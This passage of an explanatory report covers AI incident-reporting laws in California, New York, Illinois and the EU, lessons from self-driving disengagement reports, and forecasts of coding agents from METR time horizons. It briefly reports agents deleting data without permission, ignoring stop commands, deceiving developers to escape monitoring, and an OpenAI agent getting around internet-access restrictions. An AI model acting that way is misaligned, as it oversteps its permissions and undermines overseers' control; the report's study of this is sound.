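Dates within a database can mislead too. The AI Incident Database dates one of the Anthropic cases, involving Claude Opus 4.7, to 30 July, the day it was disclosed and almost certainly not the day it happened. Editors also processed the case too late to include it in the database's May–July roundup. A researcher who used the roundups to measure agent incidents that quarter would have missed the best-known ones. Databases could largely solve this by recording when an event happened, when someone discovered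 it and when it became public.

### What the law will add

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both deadlines run from discovery, so they would not have applied during the two months in which OpenAI didn't know about the Australian case.

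The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft or alteration of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that deletes a customer's database wouldn't normally count. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model and trains no such model itself doesn't have to report.

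From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This will be the clearest public series under the new laws, but readers won't be able to compare companies because the summary must be anonymous and aggregated. They also won't be able to calculate an incident rate, since the law doesn't require the summary to include the number of tasks or hours.

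The numbers may also be too small for a trend. If an unchanged risk produces two incidents a year on average, and they occur independently, the chance of four or more in a given year is:

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 14%

A doubling in the count would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous, and a year with no incidents, which also has a 14% chance, would be equally weak evidence of safety.

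New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services that will issue yearly reports. These could become a second public series if they include incident counts. Adding New York's count to California's would count many incidents twice, since the same developers must report to both states.

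Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company's incident records are complete, which would help estimate the unknown d in the formula above. But the audits would produce a trend only if auditors published the same figures for every company each year.

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly than California does. Besides death and serious harm to health, its definition includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider too slow for an emergency that needs a response within hours. These deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and the rules for those systems aren't yet in force.

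Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, under a separate duty. A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so the reports could include agent incidents in which nobody was hurt. However, the Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish a yearly count, so the reports may inform regulators without producing public trend data.

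All these duties raise d, the share of incidents that someone reports. If California's figure rises between its first two summaries, the reason may be only that companies have learned what to report. The first year or two would therefore make a poor baseline for a trend.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report the number of disengagements each year. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Each company also reported the miles it had driven, the type of road and the cause of each disengagement.

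The reports therefore had a denominator, in this case miles driven, which AI incident databases lack. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. Newspapers ranked companies by this rate every year.

The rankings meant little, because companies had to judge for themselves whether safety had required the driver to take over. Google replayed events in a simulator to decide which ones to report. Apple at first counted nearly every disengagement and reported roughly one per mile for 2018. From July of that year it also kept a separate count of "important" disengagements, which came to about one per 2,000 miles, mostly because the definition was narrower.

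The miles weren't equal either, because a car on a quiet suburban road meets fewer problems than one in central San Francisco. A company could also improve its figure by testing difficult situations in another state or on a private track. The reports gave companies a bad incentive on safety, since a cautious driver who took over early made the company look worse. They also covered only testing, so once a company ran a commercial service under a different permit, the miles and failures from that service were not counted.

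The DMV has since replaced the general count of disengagements with required reports of specific events, including system failures that affect driving, vehicles that stop and can't move, and hard braking. A sensor can record hard braking using a fixed threshold, whereas a disengagement depended on someone's opinion of what might have happened.

Regulators of AI agents could make the same choice from the start. "Loss of control" leaves as much room for judgement as "disengagement" did. A company could instead count the times an agent deleted data without permission, used a password outside its task, or kept working after a stop command, and divide by the hours its agents ran. These events are narrower than the ones people fear most, but two companies that reviewed the same log should get nearly the same number.

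## Forecasting coding agents from past trends

Most forecasts of coding agents extend the trend line of METR's time horizon past the last measurement. The series is long, and it is measured in hours of human work, which have no upper limit, unlike a percentage score.

### The case for extending the line

Kwa and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced the time horizon. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the best models' time horizons grew from two seconds to about 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. On a logarithmic scale, the models released in between lie close to a straight line. Anyone who predicted from intuition that progress would soon level off would have been wrong throughout those six years.

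The trend is also so steep that errors in its level would change the forecast dates little. If every measured time horizon were ten times too long, agents would reach each milestone 3.3 doublings later, which is less than two years at the paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues therefore expected that, even with an error that large, agents would handle a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks within a decade.

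METR looked for signs of slower progress on realistic work and found few. It rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, although poor estimates of how long the tasks take humans probably explain some of that speed. METR acknowledges that progress could still be slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

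Kwa and colleagues chose a milestone of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that time horizon might be able to learn a project's background as an employee does. The extended trend reaches this point around mid-2029. The paper's introduction gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its conclusion ends the range in mid-2030. Using only data from 2024 and 2025 moves the date to about 2027. The researchers call the extrapolation naive and expect real forecasts to have larger errors, because the range doesn't account for changes in the trend or differences between tests and real work.

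The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends its method more than any particular forecast. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method as writing down a detailed path, comparing it with later events, and then making the forecast faster or slower. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, admits that vague predictions are more likely to come true but thinks specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

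### A one-year projection

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes when it came out in November 2025. Extending that figure with METR's three doubling times gives very different results:

| First year of data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time horizon in November 2026 | Date of reaching 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
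| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | February 2027 |

The slowest trend leads to tasks of about two and a half working days, and the fastest to tasks of more than two working weeks. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so they couldn't show which of the three projections was right. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe METR's chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026, six months before the projection's end date.

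Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, came out about 74 days after Opus 4.5. The three trends predicted between 6.9 and 9.5 hours for that date, and METR measured 12 hours. On METR's private tasks alone, the figure was 7 hours 11 minutes, between the slow and middle trends. In this case, whether progress looks faster or slower than the middle trend depends on a handful of public tasks.

The starting value is almost as uncertain as the growth rate. The margin of error for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from about 3 to 12 hours. After a year, the slowest trend reaches 43 hours if it starts from 12, while the fastest reaches 51 hours if it starts from 3. Over several years the growth rate matters much more. Kwa and colleagues also trust it more than the time horizons themselves, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's time horizon in the same direction.

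*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to a workday, a week, a month and a year of human labour. It refits the line 10,000 times with different selections of models to get a range of dates. The paper notes that this range reflects only the choice of models, not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Following METR's rule, it also leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours. This excludes unreliable figures, but it can also bias the trend downwards, because a model that improves faster than expected is more likely to cross the limit and be left out.

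All these projections assume that one doubling is as hard as another. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and comparing those estimates with how long the tasks take people. Between two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

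The best models' time horizons crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 reached about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The trends that start in 2023 and 2024 include that period, so the easy stretch may explain some of their speed, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which favors extrapolation. But nobody knows whether this relationship holds for tasks that take several weeks, since METR's set has none.

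### From even odds to dependable work

A 50% time horizon describes tasks that an agent fails half the time, and few people would leave an agent alone with work on those terms. To estimate the time horizon at a higher success rate, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% time horizon h is its half-life:

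chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, and that failing any one of them can end the attempt. If h is the time horizon for a 50% chance of success, the time horizon for a chance p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. This is about a third of h at 80% and a seventieth of h at 99%.

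On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The table compares the half-life model with two curves that pass through both points: METR's logistic curve and a Weibull curve, which allows the chance of failure per minute to rise or fall during a task.

| Chance of success | Half-life model | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
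| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The half-life model's 80% figure is more than three times the 27 minutes METR measured. Doubling METR's figure, the largest change its alternative methods produced, would still give only 54 minutes. The half-life model and the logistic curve agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of nearly 40 at 99%.

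The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons also determines how long users must wait for 80% success on longer tasks. Raising the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.4 doublings. If it grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, an agent should manage 80% success on five-hour tasks ten months after Opus 4.5 on the fastest trend, and nearly two years after it on the slowest. Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons grew at almost the same rate up to 2025. Readers commenting on *METR time horizons now 10x/year* noticed that the 50% horizon had since grown faster. METR's March 2026 correction probably removed part of that difference.

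Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found that for every model the chance of failure seemed to fall as a task went on. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. But the Weibull curve fitted better than the logistic for only seven of 14 models, so the data don't favour either. The curves diverge more when fitted to all the results than when fitted to two points, and Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% time horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He concludes that time horizons are deeply uncertain at 99% success, the level much useful work requires. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

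Such a curve may not show how failures happen. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes, with a constant chance of failure per minute within each task. The agent solves 75% of ten-minute tasks and 62% of 20-minute ones, so extending tasks from ten minutes to 20 keeps 83% of the successes. Extending them from 50 minutes to 60 keeps 98%. The agent seems to become less likely to fail as it works, but only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the tasks with the longer half-life.

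Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects METR's curves in general, and uses repeated attempts to look for an answer. If the chance of failure stays constant during a task, and some further assumptions hold, solving a one-hour task twice should be as likely as solving a two-hour task once. For the five leading models in METR's original data, solving the shorter task twice was more likely. Taken at face value, this means the chance of failure rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton found. With METR's newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

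Another, simpler explanation from Zhao is that human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent, so an agent might always solve some hour-long tasks and never solve others. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks of about two hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

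If that explanation is right, the seven-second figure is too low for anyone who can choose which tasks to give an agent. An agent may be dependable on many tasks that take a person hours, and a company could identify those tasks by running each kind several times. The 99% time horizon would still be a reasonable warning to someone who assigns tasks by length alone.

In the post announcing their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton object to extrapolation for a different reason. They expect the jump from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%. A straight line through their scores would make the second jump ten times easier and bring agents to 100% reliability in three years.

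Someone who believes in METR's trend can accept this and still be optimistic, because an exponential trend also multiplies the time horizon by the same factor in each equal period. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, each tenfold cut in the failure rate at a given task length takes about 5.7 doublings of the time horizon. That is 17 months on the fastest trend and about three years on the slowest. At either rate, agents would keep becoming more reliable but wouldn't reach 100%. Rabanser and colleagues consider reliability of 99.9% or more necessary for unsupervised high-stakes work. They doubt that agents are on track to reach it, though they say they could be wrong.

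### How earlier forecasts did

The AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events through the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This estimate gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but the project prefers the category figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The project later put the pace at about 75%.

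Coding produced both the worst miss and one of the best results. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual agent reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path the project originally published, which contained an error. The project discloses both figures, but a forecast is easier to meet when the forecaster can choose between two paths afterwards.

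Being on pace at the end of 2025 was also weak evidence that agents would stay on pace in 2026, because *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate. Its path requires an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the 27 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.5 would take a doubling roughly every 50 days, much faster than any of METR's trends. METR's tasks are far too short to measure a three-week horizon.

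A survey of 421 people gives a broader record, though most of them were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
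| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were much better than assuming nothing would change. On Cybench, forecasters who explained their answers tended to stress the test's difficulty rather than extrapolate from past scores, which supports the case for extrapolation.

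Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too optimistic, possibly in part because some of the test's problems were faulty. Epoch AI doubted that these had held scores down, because other analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit soon afterwards implied that at least 16% were, which would put the test's real ceiling at about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

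The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated the top score on another coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, which consists of difficult competition problems. The median forecast was 14%, but the best model reached 33%. Forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated results on coding tests.

In the survey, respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later. Predicting test scores well therefore doesn't show whose longer-term view is right. Two people can agree on next year's score and still disagree about what it means for programmers' jobs.

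Forecasters have also tried to predict METR's results from other tests, which is useful because METR takes weeks to test a model. Before METR published its figure for Opus 4.6, one forecaster polled their online followers, whose average guess was 7.9 hours. The forecaster's statistical model, built on ten other tests, gave a much higher estimate. The forecaster distrusted that estimate because companies choose which scores to publish, and guessed 8.7 hours. METR first published a figure of 14.5 hours, which it later corrected. Adding one new Google model's scores to the forecaster's calculation then changed the estimated difficulty of two tests and reversed the ranking of Opus 4.6 and its OpenAI rival.

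Long-term forecasts have been less stable than the trend. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for automated coding to later dates. In late 2026, after METR reported on research inside Anthropic, the project published one of several new updates that moved towards earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on these updates, Zvi agrees with their direction but asks why forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph.

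### Tests and real research

Arvind Narayanan, who leads the Princeton group, gives a reason to doubt even forecasts that predict test scores correctly. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argues that people are wrong to read rising scores as a sign that agents will soon take their jobs, because other things also determine whether anyone can use an agent. The survey's revenue forecast is some evidence against him. Respondents predicted test scores fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half, so customers were paying for AI sooner than even optimists expected. But revenue doesn't show how much of the work customers could leave unchecked.

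In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with records of real work. He uses OpenAI's data on its own research and reads the success rate on real tasks as flat in early 2026. METR's time horizons rose steeply over the same months.

A flat success rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents have stopped improving, because researchers may give them harder tasks whenever a better model arrives, as in the earlier example of a falling merge rate. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same tasks.

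*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later post by Naam, partly addresses this problem by using task length. It reports that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend predict. This comparison is fairer than one of total success rates, although tasks of the same length can still become harder. But four months is a short period. METR's three trends would multiply the time horizon by 1.5, 1.9 or 2.6 in that time, so slow growth at OpenAI is strong evidence against the fastest trend and much weaker evidence against the slowest.

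Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail. The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes METR's report on the company, which finds that progress sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. METR's researchers guess that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on private data, so outsiders can't check the result.

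Both findings could be correct, because agents that still fail at long research tasks can speed up a laboratory by doing many short ones. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's time horizons as the length of real projects that an agent can finish alone. It is weaker evidence that agents have stopped improving, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### What can break the trend

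A line fitted to past results doesn't show what caused them. The clearest break in the trend so far came with reasoning models in 2024, after which Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so Epoch AI can't say which change mattered most. That makes it harder to judge how long the faster pace will last.

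*METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the faster growth is temporary, because companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computation, but not once it becomes a large part. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If growth then returned to the old rate, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would still leave time horizons about 11 times as long as on the old trend. Someone who extended the old line would be right about the later growth rate but would expect every later milestone two years too late.

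Epoch AI's Capabilities Index showed no slowdown by September 2026, but rising costs could still cause one. The same post forecasts that further growth in computing power after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of progress already costs more than the last. AI could offset this by speeding up research, but Naam calculates that its contribution to research would have to be five to ten times stronger before progress could sustain itself.

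Company decisions can also interrupt a trend. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until late that month. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

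METR's trend uses release dates, so withheld models are missing from it and delayed ones appear late. Suppose a company finishes models with time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours in January, May and September, so the horizon doubles every four months. If the company withholds the September model, the chart stops at 20 hours and seems to show a plateau. If it then releases an 80-hour model the following January, the chart shows a fourfold rise in the eight months since May and returns to the earlier trend.

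A four-month pause in training would look the same at first, but every later model would come out four months late. During the gap, nobody could tell from the public chart alone whether the company was withholding a better model or had stopped building one. The difference matters to a government worried about what agents can do inside a laboratory, but it hardly affects a business waiting to buy one.

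Releases by competitors can hide the gap, since the trend follows the best model from any company. Developers could make such gaps visible by publishing when each model finished training, including models they don't release, and by letting a group such as METR test the unreleased ones too.
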